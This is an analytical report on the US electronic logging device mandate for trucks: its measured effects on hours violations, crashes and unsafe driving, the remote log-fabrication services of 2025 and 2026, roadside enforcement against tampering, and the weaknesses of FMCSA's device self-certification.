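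It also depends on which dates are compared. In the table above, crashes among the same owner-operators rose 3.9 percent, from 154 a week to 160. Chance would typically move a weekly count of that size by about 12 in either direction. Averaging over many weeks reduces that noise, but bad weather and heavy traffic are harder to average out because they affect thousands of trucks at once. Across all carriers, crashes rose 11 percent, from 1,717 a week before the mandate to 1,912 during the winter of light enforcement, then fell to 1,703. A swing that large makes an effect of a few percent very hard to detect.

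This is why the working paper could report estimates of extra crashes and still find no statistically significant change for small carriers. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* puts the estimates at 2,290 to 3,266 more crashes a year. The researchers write in the abstract that crashes at small carriers "did not fall relative to large carriers, and may have increased". The university's summary of the published article is equally cautious. The violation results are more reliable because the changes are several times larger, and Balthrop told Lockridge that he considers violations the less noisy measure.

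A benefit as small as the one FMCSA forecast could also have gone undetected. FMCSA expected to prevent 1,844 crashes, about 2 percent of the roughly 89,000 a year that the weekly counts imply. Even if the whole benefit had gone to carriers with 20 trucks or fewer, it would have cut their crashes by only 5 or 6 percent. The data make a large improvement in the first months unlikely, but they don't show that the mandate made crashes more common.

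Overdrive objected that the study counted crashes regardless of fault. Using fault records might have made the results less accurate, though. Lockridge describes other work by Balthrop and Scott on an FMCSA programme that lets carriers dispute responsibility for a crash. Carriers with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes, and carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of their 8,291. An owner-operator who drives all day has no staff to file the paperwork, so counting only at-fault crashes would make the large carriers look safer by comparison.

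Writing for the Truckload Carriers Association in *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner call it misguided to think that the mandate's main goal was to reduce crashes. But FMCSA counted prevented crashes among the rule's benefits.

### Offense displacement

The university's summary describes the drop in hours violations and the rise in unsafe driving as "offense displacement", a shift from violations that are monitored to ones that are not.

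Suppose a driver has to deliver a load 650 miles away and averages 55 miles an hour. The drive takes 49 minutes longer than the legal limit of 11 hours. With a paper log, the driver could keep going and write down 11 hours. With an ELD, a driver who obeys the limit at the same speed has to stop 45 miles short and rest for 10 hours before finishing the trip. A driver who averages just over 59 miles an hour can deliver the load within the limit.

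Speed on the open road has to change by more than the average does. If 100 of those miles pass through towns and roadworks at 40 miles an hour, the driver has to average almost 65 over the other 550, rather than 59. If a delay at a warehouse leaves only 10 hours of the 14-hour window for driving, the whole trip has to average 65.

FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes a real case of this kind. Lisa and Lee Schmitt came on duty in Minnesota at 9 a.m. to pick up a load of eggs. A trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m., and they had to stop driving by 11 p.m. The drive to Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would take about six hours, and the customer expected them at 9 the next morning. They arrived with time to spare. But if delays had left them half an hour away at 11 p.m., they could not have driven again until 9 a.m.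 and would have missed the appointment. Lee Schmitt said that drivers using paper logs did go over the limit, but nearly all of them went to bed when they were tired.

Pay by the mile, which people usually blame for the rush, can't fully explain it. At 58.5 cents a mile, driving one mile an hour faster earns a driver another 58.5 cents for each hour at the wheel, whether the day has 11 driving hours or 13. A shorter day therefore gives drivers a new reason to hurry only when something else is fixed, such as an appointment, a place to park or an income they need. Those conditions are common in trucking, especially for small carriers. Large carriers can often leave a trailer at the warehouse and drive off with a full one, as MHL News points out, while an owner-operator with a single trailer has to wait.

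The study does not track whether the same drivers who stopped falsifying logs started speeding, so displacement remains an inference from two trends in the same group of carriers. Land Line reports that in a survey of members by the research foundation of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, 69 percent said they had felt more pressure to drive in unsafe road conditions since the mandate. This appears to be the unrepresentative survey that Levy mentioned.

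### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a general theory of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time or attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or none.

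A small example shows how this works. Let *h* be a driver's effort to stay within the hours limits and *s* the effort put into driving carefully. The ELD sets a reward *r* for *h*, in the form of fines and lost days that the driver avoids. Nobody rewards *s*, but the driver has reasons of their own to avoid a crash. Suppose the driver's net benefit is

*rh* + *s* − ½*h*² − ½*s*² − ½*hs*

The two squared terms make each kind of effort harder as the driver does more of it. The last term makes the two compete, because a driver who obeys the hours limit has to make up the lost time elsewhere. With *r* = 1, the driver does best by choosing *h* = *s* = 0.67. If stricter enforcement raises *r* to 1.25, the best choice becomes *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. The driver now complies more and drives less carefully, although the reasons for driving carefully have not changed.

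The result depends on the minus sign in front of the last term. If keeping legal hours leaves drivers better rested, careful driving becomes easier and the sign could be plus. The model would then predict that stricter enforcement improves both compliance with the hours rules and careful driving. FMCSA in effect assumed a plus sign, but Scott and his colleagues' results for small carriers seem to fit a minus sign better.

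The theory suggests two remedies. An overseer can also measure the neglected task, roughly as a carrier does when it tracks speed, or it can relax the pressure on the measured task. Scott has argued for the second, telling FreightWaves that drivers should be able to extend a day by 15 to 30 minutes to reach a safer place to stop or to get through bad traffic.

### Carriers that chose the devices

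Evidence from before the mandate had looked more favorable to electronic logs. In FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers that had bought the recorders voluntarily. Hickman, Guo and colleagues published a journal version, *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices* (2017). The data covered 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes, many of them too minor to appear in government records. Unlike Scott and his colleagues, the team knew each truck's mileage. They also adjusted for the year, the carrier, the route type and other safety equipment on the truck.

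Trucks with recorders had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile than trucks without them, and 5.1 percent fewer crashes that the carriers judged preventable. They also had 53 percent fewer violations of the driving limits. The team found no statistically significant difference in government-recordable crashes or in crashes related to fatigue, and attributed this to small numbers.

Preventable crashes fell by less than half as much as crashes overall, which is odd. If recorders work by keeping tired drivers off the road, preventable crashes should fall by more, since falling asleep at the wheel is a preventable mistake. Crashes the driver could not have prevented must have fallen by more than the overall 11.7 percent. A log can do little to stop other people from hitting a truck, so the trucks with recorders probably differed in some other way that made them safer, such as newer equipment or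 quieter routes.

Carriers did not assign recorders at random. The team dropped a twelfth carrier from the analysis because it had deliberately put them in new drivers' trucks. The violation result is also weaker than it looks, because the whole data set contained only 970 hours violations. The carriers studied were mostly large ones whose drivers seldom broke the rules in the first place.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. A large carrier that chooses to buy recorders can use them to plan loads and coach drivers, and it loses few working hours because its drivers were mostly legal already. An owner-operator who is forced to buy one may lose the extra hours that made the schedule possible and gain little in return. So even if the voluntary adopters' results were sound, they were a poor guide to the effects of a mandate. FMCSA warns in its report that its sample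 may not represent the industry.

There may also have been few fatigue-related crashes for the mandate to prevent. Estimates of the share of truck crashes caused by fatigue vary widely. The working paper used a range from 1.4 percent to just under 4 percent, according to Land Line. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* cites a federal study that put the figure at 13 percent and considers that too low, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) mentions estimates of up to 20 percent for trucks and buses. If better compliance prevented a tenth of fatigue crashes, total crashes would fall by 0.4 percent at the 4 percent estimate and by 2 percent at the 20 percent estimate. A modest increase in speeding could easily offset either reduction.

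Even if every driver obeyed the hours limits, some would still drive tired. FMCSA acknowledges in its 2014 report that the limits allow driving at any time of day, including the hours when people are naturally sleepiest.

### Objections to the comparison

The short window is an obvious weakness. Five months of strict enforcement reveal little about what drivers do once they have learned to plan around the device, or once customers have adjusted their schedules. The drivers' association's foundation also pointed out that states can take months to report their data. Missing reports from the summer of 2018 would make the later period look safer than it was, so this flaw probably hides an increase in crashes rather than creating a false one. The government's records also do not show which small carriers were exempt, and including them dilutes any effect the mandate had on the others.

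The comparison carriers are a bigger worry. A handful of companies with thousands of trucks each were used to estimate what would have happened without the mandate to tens of thousands of people driving their own truck. Before the mandate, the two groups differed in how they found loads, supervised drivers and dealt with warehouses. The method can account for permanent differences like these, but it fails if something else in 2018 affected small carriers more than large ones.

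Freight demand could have done that. 2018 was a boom year for trucking, and high prices encourage independent drivers to take more loads and new owner-operators to enter the business. The researchers adjusted for new registrations and for the Cass freight index, which tracks shipping across the country. But a national index has the same value for every carrier in a given week, so it can't show whether small carriers gained more of the extra freight than large ones. Overdrive was right to complain that the study had no measure of miles driven.

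This objection seriously weakens the crash result, because a few percent more driving would be enough to produce a few percent more crashes. It weakens the unsafe driving result less. For mileage alone to explain the raw increase, owner-operators would have needed to drive over 40 percent more miles in a year when the law had just made it harder for them to work long days. A boom could still have made drivers rush by filling their week with tight deadlines, and the study cannot fully separate that effect from the pressure of the hours limits.

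Inspectors may also have changed their behavior. Spot Inc's *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a logistics company's blog post about the article, raises the possibility that officers assumed any driver with an ELD was legal, much as Levy had observed. Officers who found fewer violations in the logs might also have looked for other offenses and written more speeding tickets. This would have affected small carriers most, because their logs were the ones in which inspectors had been finding violations. Nobody has ruled this out. Speed measurements from the trucks themselves, before and after the deadline, would help because they do not depend on what officers look for.

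### Road deaths after 2018

Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, studied deaths rather than crashes. He also used difference-in-differences and found that the mandate did not reduce motor vehicle deaths and may have increased them. That agrees with the earlier study, but deaths are an even weaker test of the forecast. FMCSA expected to save 26 lives a year, and Land Line reports 4,587 fatal crashes involving large trucks or buses in 2017. A saving of well under 1 percent would be too small to distinguish from year-to-year variation.

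The raw trends since then also give no sign that the mandate made roads safer. The number of fatal truck and bus crashes was almost the same in 2020, at 4,588, even though the pandemic had emptied many roads. FreightWaves reports that fatal truck crashes per mile rose 5.4 percent between 2016 and 2020, and that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found that truck crashes causing injury or death had risen steadily since the mandate took effect.

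None of these trends has a comparison group, and total US traffic deaths rose 14 percent over the same years, from 37,473 in 2017 to 42,795 in 2022, according to Land Line. Most vehicles on the road were cars, which have no electronic log.

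## Fabricated electronic logs in 2025 and 2026

Hours violations fell after 2017 largely because an ELD records driving time whether or not the driver wants it to. By 2025, carriers could pay to have that record rewritten. Staff at the device seller, or at an office working for the carrier, opened the driver's log remotely, often from abroad, and replaced the actual hours with hours that fell within the legal limits.

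Earlier ways of cheating an ELD, such as ghost logs and the misuse of personal conveyance, usually left its mileage data intact. Overdrive's *Are inspectors missing an easy way to catch HOS cheats* explains that lawful edits also leave a trace, and that the driver must approve any edits the office makes.

Jeremy Disbrow, the roadside inspection specialist at CVSA, said in Overdrive's *ELD tampering* (2025) that inspectors were finding fabricated logs, which someone had altered completely without leaving any sign of an edit. He said many were wrong by hundreds or thousands of miles when compared with shipping papers or weighing receipts. A device that allows this breaks the federal specifications, but sellers certified their own products and FMCSA did not test them.

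### Log editing by phone

The same July 2025 article describes two sales calls. In the first, AVN Logistics Group offered the owner-operator Ilya Denisenko log editing, along with dispatching and oversize permits. When Overdrive contacted the company, a representative first said it could add driving time after a driver had run out of hours, then insisted that it made only legal edits. The second call was to Hector Adrien Esquivel Rodriguez, a dispatcher, from Logbook Hub, which advertised on Facebook that it would fix a driver's logbook for $30 a week. He asked whether it could help someone who had reached both the 11-hour and 14-hour limits and needed to drive for one more hour. "Yes, totally," the caller said, and added that drivers could text a number at any time of day.

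Two calls can't show how common the service was, but these companies were evidently not afraid to offer it to strangers. Disbrow said that CVSA had heard only isolated reports until about the middle of 2024 and many more over the following year, as inspectors learned the technique. Some of that increase must therefore come from better detection. In August 2026 Overdrive reported that the team behind a device FMCSA had removed from its list spoke of "huge" demand from carriers. (A seller in that position has an obvious reason to blame its customers.)

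Two cases provide better evidence that the service works. In April 2026 the CBS programme 60 Minutes played a recording of a device company altering a driver's log, according to Overdrive's *Super Ego accused of ELD cheating, stealing driver pay in '60 Minutes'*. Super Ego, the company at the centre of the programme, replied that it leases equipment and is not a carrier. In October, Overdrive reported that FMCSA officials and the Illinois State Police had watched a driver call a device provider and get his hours reset. The driver's fleet wanted to show them how easy it was.

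Disbrow described a typical case in which the driver does not alter the log. The carrier tells drivers to get in touch when they run out of hours, then contacts a third party, often outside the United States. The third party quickly removes the violations and, in many cases, falsifies electronic supporting documents to match. A decade earlier, Levy had found dispatchers suggesting tricks and handing out spare accounts, whereas the carrier in Disbrow's account buys the falsification as a regular service.

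### Extra Mile International

Former drivers have made such accusations against Extra Mile International, a 207-truck carrier in Orland Park, Illinois, in a state court case. Overdrive's *Chicago-area fleet Extra Mile International ran massive ELD cheating network* (2026) describes sworn statements from about half a dozen drivers who say the company ran a group chat on Telegram, an encrypted messaging app, where drivers could get extra hours added to their logs. One said a dispatcher told them to download the app so the company could "fix" their hours. Another said the company offered to reset the 70-hour count without the 34 hours off that the rules require. The statements include screenshots of conversations about resetting logs.

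All the drivers say the company fired them and removed them from the chat in 2024 or 2025, so they have a grievance. Dan Micovic of the company's safety department told the magazine that departing drivers tell "all kinds of stories and assumptions" and have "no actual proof". He also said he had not worked there at the time and knew nothing about the matter.

Much of the court dispute concerns who controls the records. In May 2025 the court ordered Extra Mile and its device seller, Phoenix ELD, to preserve the hours records and the Telegram messages about them. Extra Mile's lawyers answered that the company could not do so because Phoenix controlled both. In August they said that a separate company in Serbia handled the Telegram communications. A few weeks later Nikola Mihailovic, Extra Mile's managing partner, testified that he was the Serbian company's sole owner but had no other involvement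 in it. When a lawyer asked whether Log365, a firm with the same owners as Phoenix, had been able to change the drivers' logs, Mihailovic said he did not know.

As of March 2026, Extra Mile faced a contempt hearing for failing to produce records. None of this proves that it fabricated logs, but it does show how hard it can be to establish who is responsible when a carrier, a device seller and a dispatch office abroad all have a part in one driver's record. With paper logs, the handwriting at least linked a false entry to the driver.

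### Prime Route and the driver's choice

Overdrive's *Prime Route Transport, a Super Ego chameleon fleet, accused of ELD cheating* tells the story of John Brashers, who leased a truck to drive for Prime Route, a carrier with about 75 trucks. Brashers said that when he was short of time on a load, a fleet manager told him to call a number to "fix your clock". He showed the magazine a video of one such call, in which someone tells him to turn Bluetooth off and on again. When the device reconnects, he has more driving hours available.

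Brashers said he had no choice about the resets. If he warned that a load would be late, the company told him he had enough hours and had to deliver it. If the dispatcher could not reach him, a fleet manager would call the number and have the log reset. He said Prime Route wanted 4,000 miles a week. A driver would have to average 57 miles an hour to cover that distance, even if he spent all 70 hours of a legal working week driving, with none for loading, fuel or inspections.

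He was also in a poor position to refuse, because he had failed a drug test while recovering from surgery and was struggling to find steady work. His payment records showed more than 3,400 miles in five days and $8,700 in gross revenue, of which he took home $633, or about 19 cents a mile. The median among the employee drivers Viscelli interviewed was 58.5 cents a mile.

Prime Route did not deny the log allegations when the magazine first asked. It denied "any wrongdoing" after publication, as Overdrive's *Prime Route responds to ELD cheating allegations* (2026) reports. The company said the article relied on incomplete or unverified information and that it had paid Brashers according to his contract, but it did not explain the video. The video is good evidence that someone remotely added hours to Brashers's log, but the claims that this person worked for Prime Route and that Brashers had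 to go along with it depend on his word.

Inspectors recorded 81 hours-of-service violations in 175 inspections of Prime Route, which is odd for a carrier accused of producing logs that showed no violations. Perhaps the resets sometimes came too late, inspectors detected them, or many of the violations were of some other kind.

In November 2026 Overdrive published accounts from other drivers who said their fleets made them drive 16, 18 or even 22 hours a day, kept watch on the police and used or threatened violence. People who leave a carrier on bad terms have reason to say it forced them, and some drivers surely want the extra hours. But drivers from different fleets agree on who arranged the resets. Federal rules already prohibit carriers from coercing drivers, though a driver who invokes them has to report the company that assigns their loads. *The high cost of driver coercion* (Heller,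 2026) revisited that prohibition as FMCSA stepped up its action on ELDs.

If the employer arranges the false log, giving the employer more data about the driver won't help. The driver is a possible witness, and inspectors and courts need ways to hear from drivers without the drivers losing their jobs.

### The crash in Terrell, Texas

In the most serious known case, a driver for the carrier Hope Trans fell asleep at the wheel in Terrell, Texas, and killed five people. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the driver had been on duty for about 47.8 hours, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *ELD registry cleanup*. The driver may not have been driving for all of that time, but was more than 33 hours past the end of the 14-hour window.

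The Commercial Carrier Journal writes that the truck's ELD, from Ontime Logs, "allowed" the driver to operate for that long. An ELD cannot stop a truck, so the device could only have contributed to the crash by hiding the driver's hours from anyone who might have intervened. FMCSA removed that model from its list in November 2025 and, as usual, did not say which requirement it had failed.

Fatigue may cause only a small share of truck crashes overall, as some estimates suggest, but this case shows that a driver who has been on duty for two days is extremely dangerous. A single crash cannot show how often fabricated logs lead to deaths.

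### A rule for logs that cannot be reconstructed

Before April 2026, inspectors who found a false log could order the driver off the road only if they could prove that the driver's true hours exceeded one of the limits at that moment. They could do this for a small lie, such as a fuel stop logged as rest, by correcting the entry and adding up the hours again. But if the driver had invented several whole days, inspectors had no true hours to add up and could not prove that the driver was over a limit, so larger fabrications protected drivers better.

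CVSA closed this gap by making ELD tampering a separate ground for an out-of-service order from April 1, 2026. *ELD-tampering out-of-service orders* (Dills, 2026) describes the inspection bulletin that separates tampering from an ordinary false log. The old rule applies if the inspector can work out roughly when the driver drove and rested, according to *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (Overdrive, 2026). Otherwise, the driver must stop at once for 10 hours (Transport Topics, 2026). The inspector no longer has to show that the driver was over a limit.

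### How inspectors find a false log

Inspectors still have to notice that something is wrong, but Disbrow said in Transport Topics' *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification* that tampered devices "usually look perfect". An officer who trusts a clean electronic log, as many did in Levy's fieldwork, will let the truck go.

In Overdrive's *Roadcheck*, an inspector gave an example of how an officer can detect a false log. A driver pulls into a scale in Lebanon, New Hampshire, with bloodshot eyes and a cold, half-empty energy drink. His log shows that he has just come out of the sleeper berth with nearly all his driving hours left. In the cab, the officer finds a fuel receipt from New Haven, Connecticut, dated four hours earlier. The truck can't have been in New Haven if the driver was resting in it near Lebanon, so the log is false. Because tampering is punished with a ticket and isn't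 a crime, the officer needs only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than the "probable cause" required in criminal cases.

Arizona's troopers use the same approach more systematically. They compare the log with all the supporting documents and the driver's account, according to Overdrive's *Arizona logs 281 ELD-cheat OOS violations from just 115 driver inspections*. They also look for signs of fatigue, such as slurred speech or erratic lane changes.

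This method depends on having reliable documents. A fuel station's receipt is useful because the station has no stake in the driver's hours, but the driver can throw it away. A document that the carrier supplies electronically is weaker evidence, since the people who rewrite the log can also rewrite the document.

Lieutenant Chris Brooks of the Tennessee Highway Patrol told Dills (2026), in *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations*, that inspectors had even seen logs altered while the truck stood at the roadside. Tennessee troopers now photograph the evidence immediately and back it up with body-camera footage. If the office changes the log afterwards, the difference between the photograph and the screen is proof of tampering.

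Enforcement is less advanced in some other states. A New Hampshire sergeant told Overdrive that enforcement officers were "behind the curve", and inspectors at a Vermont weigh station mostly thought fabricated logs were difficult or impossible to catch.

### The first months of enforcement

Oregon had put 283 drivers out of service for tampering by May 17, 2026, about six a day, according to Overdrive's *Oregon DOT puts 283 ELD cheats out-of-service*. Arizona reported 281 violations by May 19, but it records a separate violation for each falsified day, and those violations came from about 115 inspections. Oregon therefore caught roughly two and a half times as many drivers. About half of all states recorded fewer than ten violations in the first two months, Dills reports.

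These differences probably reflect how hard inspectors looked more than where drivers cheated. Trucks on long routes cross many states in a week, so false logs among them should be about as common in Oregon as in its neighbours. Oregon's transportation department said it had been "focusing hard" on the problem for more than two years and had trained its inspectors for it. It would not describe its techniques, and Arizona would not publicise all of its methods. Secrecy is sensible if cheats would adapt, but it also slows down the states that most need to learn these methods.

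Tampering was a declared target of the three-day International Roadcheck inspection campaign in May 2026. Inspectors in the United States, Canada and Mexico issued 146 out-of-service orders for it, or 3.7 percent of driver out-of-service violations, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Medical Cards, English Proficiency Reshape Roadcheck Violations*. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) reports 54,575 inspections in total, which works out to about one tampering order for every 374 inspections.

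One in 374 is a poor estimate of how many drivers use fabricated logs. CVSA announces the campaign in advance, and an inspector told Overdrive that some of the worst offenders might not have driven that week. Many who did drive probably got past inspectors who didn't know what to look for. Oregon's six cases a day are about an eighth of the daily Roadcheck total for the whole continent, though the state has little more than 1 percent of the US population. At the other extreme, an October 2026 Overdrive headline about the views of Zach Meiborg, who runs a large fleet, included the phrase "1 million ELD fraudsters". Nobody has inspected a random sample of trucks closely enough to say where the true number falls between these figures.

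Lockridge also reports that ordinary false logs fell from 9 percent of driver out-of-service violations in 2025 to less than 6 percent in 2026. Inspectors may now count as tampering some cases they once counted as false logs, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that drivers became more honest. Together, false logs and tampering made up about 9 percent of these violations in 2026.

### The CVSA crash study

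In December 2026, CVSA published a study of carriers whose drivers were cited for tampering during Roadcheck. It combined the US inspections with two years of each carrier's crash and inspection history. *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the cited carriers' estimated crash rate was 55.7 percent higher than that of other carriers. Their driver out-of-service rate was 7.31 percent, compared with 3.42 percent for the others, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026).

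CVSA itself warns that these are associations. Tampering plausibly adds to crashes, since it lets exhausted people keep driving. But a carrier willing to fake its logs may also neglect other things, such as maintenance. Brashers said that his Prime Route truck arrived without oil and that the trailer's brakes did not work. Either fault could cause a crash even if the driver were well rested.

In the study, both the drivers and the trucks of the cited carriers failed inspections more often, which hints that such neglect matters. Faking logs doesn't itself wear out brakes, although driving far more miles without proper maintenance might. A carrier that neglects safety in general would have worn brakes, false logs and more crashes, even if the false logs didn't contribute to the crashes.

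Mileage complicates this figure, as it did the crash figures after the mandate. If the rate counts crashes per truck, part of the 55.7 percent could come from extra driving alone. That would still be bad for everyone else on the road, but it would not show that each mile was more dangerous.

The way inspectors choose trucks could also exaggerate the difference. An officer who already distrusts a carrier will probably examine its logs more closely and find more tampering. Undetected tampering shrinks the apparent difference, because it leaves some carriers that tampered in the comparison group. The cited group was also small, since Roadcheck produced only 146 tampering orders in all three countries.

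The figures are more useful for deciding whom to inspect. If carriers that tamper with their logs also crash more, whatever the reason, inspectors have good reason to look more closely at the brakes, drivers and other trucks of a carrier caught with a fabricated log. To find out whether tampering itself causes crashes, researchers would need something like a comparison of the same carriers' crash rates before and after they lost access to the service, calculated from their true mileage.

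### Whether cheating pays

In Oregon, a driver caught with completely fabricated logs gets the same 10-hour stop as for many other log violations. Whether that outweighs the gain from fabricating them depends on how likely the driver is to get caught.

Suppose that fabricated logs let a driver work 16 hours at the wheel instead of 11, a gain of 5 driving hours a day. Suppose also that getting caught costs one full day of 11 driving hours. If *p* is the chance of getting caught on any given day, cheating pays on average as long as

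5 > 11*p*

The two sides are equal when *p* is 5/11, or about 45 percent. With no other penalty, inspectors would have to catch the driver almost every other day to make cheating unprofitable. If a driver who is caught also loses that day's 5 extra hours, the break-even point falls to 5/16, or about 31 percent.

Neither assumption is unusually favorable to cheating. Meiborg estimates in FreightWaves' *ELD loopholes fueling fraud, driving good carriers out of business, experts warn* that compliant fleets run up to 2,500 miles a week and fleets with manipulated logs up to 5,000. At 55 miles an hour, the difference is about 6.5 hours a day, seven days a week. Meiborg competes with the fleets he accuses, and both figures are upper limits. The assumed penalty is probably too high, because every driver has to sleep, and a stop that begins at bedtime takes away little driving time. The stop may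 also go unenforced. New Hampshire's police told Overdrive that they document an out-of-service order but don't stay to watch the driver.

The actual chance of getting caught is far below 45 percent. Prime Route had 175 inspections for its 75 trucks, or about 2.3 per truck. Even if they all took place within one year and inspectors spotted every false log, a driver's chance of getting caught would be about 0.64 percent a day. The driver would then lose an average of about four minutes of driving a day to detection, compared with a gain of five hours. To cancel that gain at that detection rate, each detection would have to take away about 71 days of driving.

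The example leaves out several other losses, the smallest of which is the editing service's fee. Logbook Hub charges $30 a week, which a driver earns in about an hour and a quarter at 58.5 cents a mile and 40 miles an hour. The stop may also make a load late and lose the carrier a customer. FreightWaves' *The 2026 CVSA Roadcheck opened yesterday* (2026) points out that out-of-service orders count in carriers' federal safety scores. A bad score can hurt a carrier long after the driver is back on the road.

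Some carriers avoid that last consequence by re-registering under a new name, which is why the trade calls them chameleon carriers. Brooks told Dills that some of these fleets produce fake lease agreements at the roadside so that the violation goes on another carrier's record. The honest carrier then has to file a challenge to get the violation removed.

Disbrow told Overdrive that the violations are "the least of anyone's concerns" compared with the criminal and civil liability that would follow a crash, and the possible loss of life. For a driver awake for 20 hours at a time, this risk may well outweigh the extra pay. But a crash is unlikely on any one trip and the late load is certain, so people under pressure can easily give the risk too little weight.

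The example also treats the driver and the carrier as one party. That is accurate for an owner-operator with their own authority to haul freight, who both keeps the extra revenue and serves the 10-hour stop. At a larger carrier, the company collects the revenue from every extra load, while the driver is exhausted and may go to prison after a fatal crash. A driver who expects to be fired for refusing a reset has even less reason to care about a 10-hour stop. Longer stops would punish that driver more but change little for the dispatcher who ordered the reset.

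## Who tests the recorder: the United States, Canada and Europe

The log-editing services of 2025 and 2026 worked through devices on FMCSA's public list. Sellers could get these devices listed because US law required only the maker to test them. Canada requires an independent body to test devices. In the European Union, public authorities approve each model, licensed workshops seal it into the truck, and officers can read some of its data by radio as the truck drives past.

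### Self-certification

To register in the United States, a provider has to give FMCSA its company name, contact details and the name of someone authorized to vouch for the product. Under FMCSA's *ELD Registration and Certification*, the agency then issues an ID and authentication keys, and the provider certifies that each model meets the federal specifications. The keys can help identify which provider a log came from, but they don't protect against a provider that rewrites logs, because it can send the false version with the same keys.

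Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, points out that the resulting list "has never been a security certification", though the trade press often calls it a list of approved devices. Ben Wilkens is director of cybersecurity at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade group of freight carriers that has studied the devices' software.

The weaknesses were known early. A bulletin from NMFTA (2022) reported that the security firm IOActive had found some ELDs shipped with debugging functions still switched on, which can let an outsider examine or change the program. The devices also lacked encrypted communications and secure boot, a check at start-up that a device is running its maker's own software. IOActive also read the test plan that FMCSA had published to help makers check their products, and found that the quality assurance section contained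 only the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here."

Encryption and secure boot keep outsiders from breaking into a device. The people who edited logs for a fee mostly didn't need to break in, because they sold the devices or had the seller's access. Fixing everything on IOActive's list would therefore have made the devices safer from hackers but done little to stop the fraud.

US makers could have their devices independently tested, but they did not have to. Around the time of the mandate, PIT Group, a Canadian testing organization, offered to verify devices for the US market. Its director, Yves Provencher, told Heavy Duty Trucking that suppliers who came to it would "differentiate themselves in the market". That advantage depends on customers wanting an accurate recorder. Many do, but a carrier that hopes for a few extra driving hours a day would pay more for a device whose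 records can be falsified, and nothing stopped it from choosing one. Carriers also had many providers to choose from; *ELD Whack-a-Mole* (Lindic and Jaroslawski, 2026) counts 1,020 that self-certified.

Honest carriers suffered from the system too. Justin Sanders, a consultant who audits logs, said in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) that audits had found devices that did not report basic data such as engine hours or odometer readings. Some carriers had signed three-year contracts for products that did not do what the seller had promised. This helps to explain why the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had challenged the first rule on electronic recorders in court, wanted stricter testing once the devices were compulsory. It told FMCSA in November 2022 that self-certification had been "a major disservice to motor carriers", according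 to Land Line's *Another electronic logging device reinstated by FMCSA*.

### One program under many names

Some of the thousand or so providers sell the same product under different names. In this practice, called white-labelling, one company writes the software and sells it to others, each of which brands it and registers it with FMCSA as its own device. White-labelling is lawful and common in many industries. It lets a small firm that does dispatching or paperwork for carriers add an ELD to its services without employing a programmer.

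NMFTA's researchers compared the applications drivers use to operate the devices. Wilkens reports that some families contain more than 100 devices that share parts of their software but are sold by different companies under different names. He calls these devices "chameleon ELDs", after the chameleon carriers.

When FMCSA revokes one brand, the same software can stay in use under other brands. In August 2026 the agency revoked five devices. Joe Ohr, NMFTA's chief operating officer, told Overdrive (*Revoked ELD maker reveals 'huge' demand for HOS-cheat devices*) that those five shared underlying software with 166 more, none of which FMCSA had revoked by then. By that count, the agency had revoked about 3 percent of the devices that share the software. A carrier that lost its device could switch to one of the other 166 and have almost no new menus to learn.

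Sharing parts doesn't prove that all 171 sellers helped carriers cheat. The shared parts could be anything from the menus to the code that stores driving time, and software that lets someone rewrite a log may never be used that way. But a seller that bought its program from someone else may not know what the program allows or who else has access to it.

The anonymous seller in Overdrive's article says roughly this happened to it. The seller, an office that offered dispatch and safety services, bought ELD software from another company and registered it "to make money", under an agreement that forbade it to name the developer. After reading about log fraud, the staff looked more closely and concluded that someone could rewrite the device's logs remotely. They checked their customers, saw suspicious activity and started cancelling subscriptions. Then they withdrew the device themselves, and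 were surprised to find it in an FMCSA press release about removals.

After the removal, Overdrive reported that the seller had other registered devices available. The seller says an employee told the magazine this by mistake. Carriers then began to call and ask about "illegal services", and the seller received what it described as a "huge influx of emails". The magazine's headline describes "huge" demand for cheating devices, but one seller's account is not enough to establish that. These carriers apparently got in touch because they had learned that the seller's device was revoked and that it might have others. If that is common, publishing the names of revoked sellers without closing down their other brands shows dishonest carriers whom to contact.

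### The new vetting process

Before December 2025, a company could easily re-register a revoked device, and some did so repeatedly. FMCSA then overhauled the process. According to Bulk Transporter, staff now verify the applicant's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures. They also compare each application with active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. They can then approve the application, ask for more information, send it for further review or deny it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026) gives fraud as the reason for the change.

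FMCSA said by August 2026 that it had blocked hundreds of devices from registering since January 2025. Checking the paperwork has been very useful if most of those applications came from people who meant to sell devices for cheating, though some applications were probably just incomplete.

The new process still does not include an independent test of the device. It can catch an applicant who sends in an old name, address or photograph, but a program resubmitted under a new company and logo is harder to recognize without comparing the software. Zach Meiborg, the fleet executive who has campaigned against log fraud, told Heavy Duty Trucking that revoked providers copy their code and are back in business under a new company a week later. The overhaul dealt with new applications, but hundreds of devices had already joined the list under the old process.

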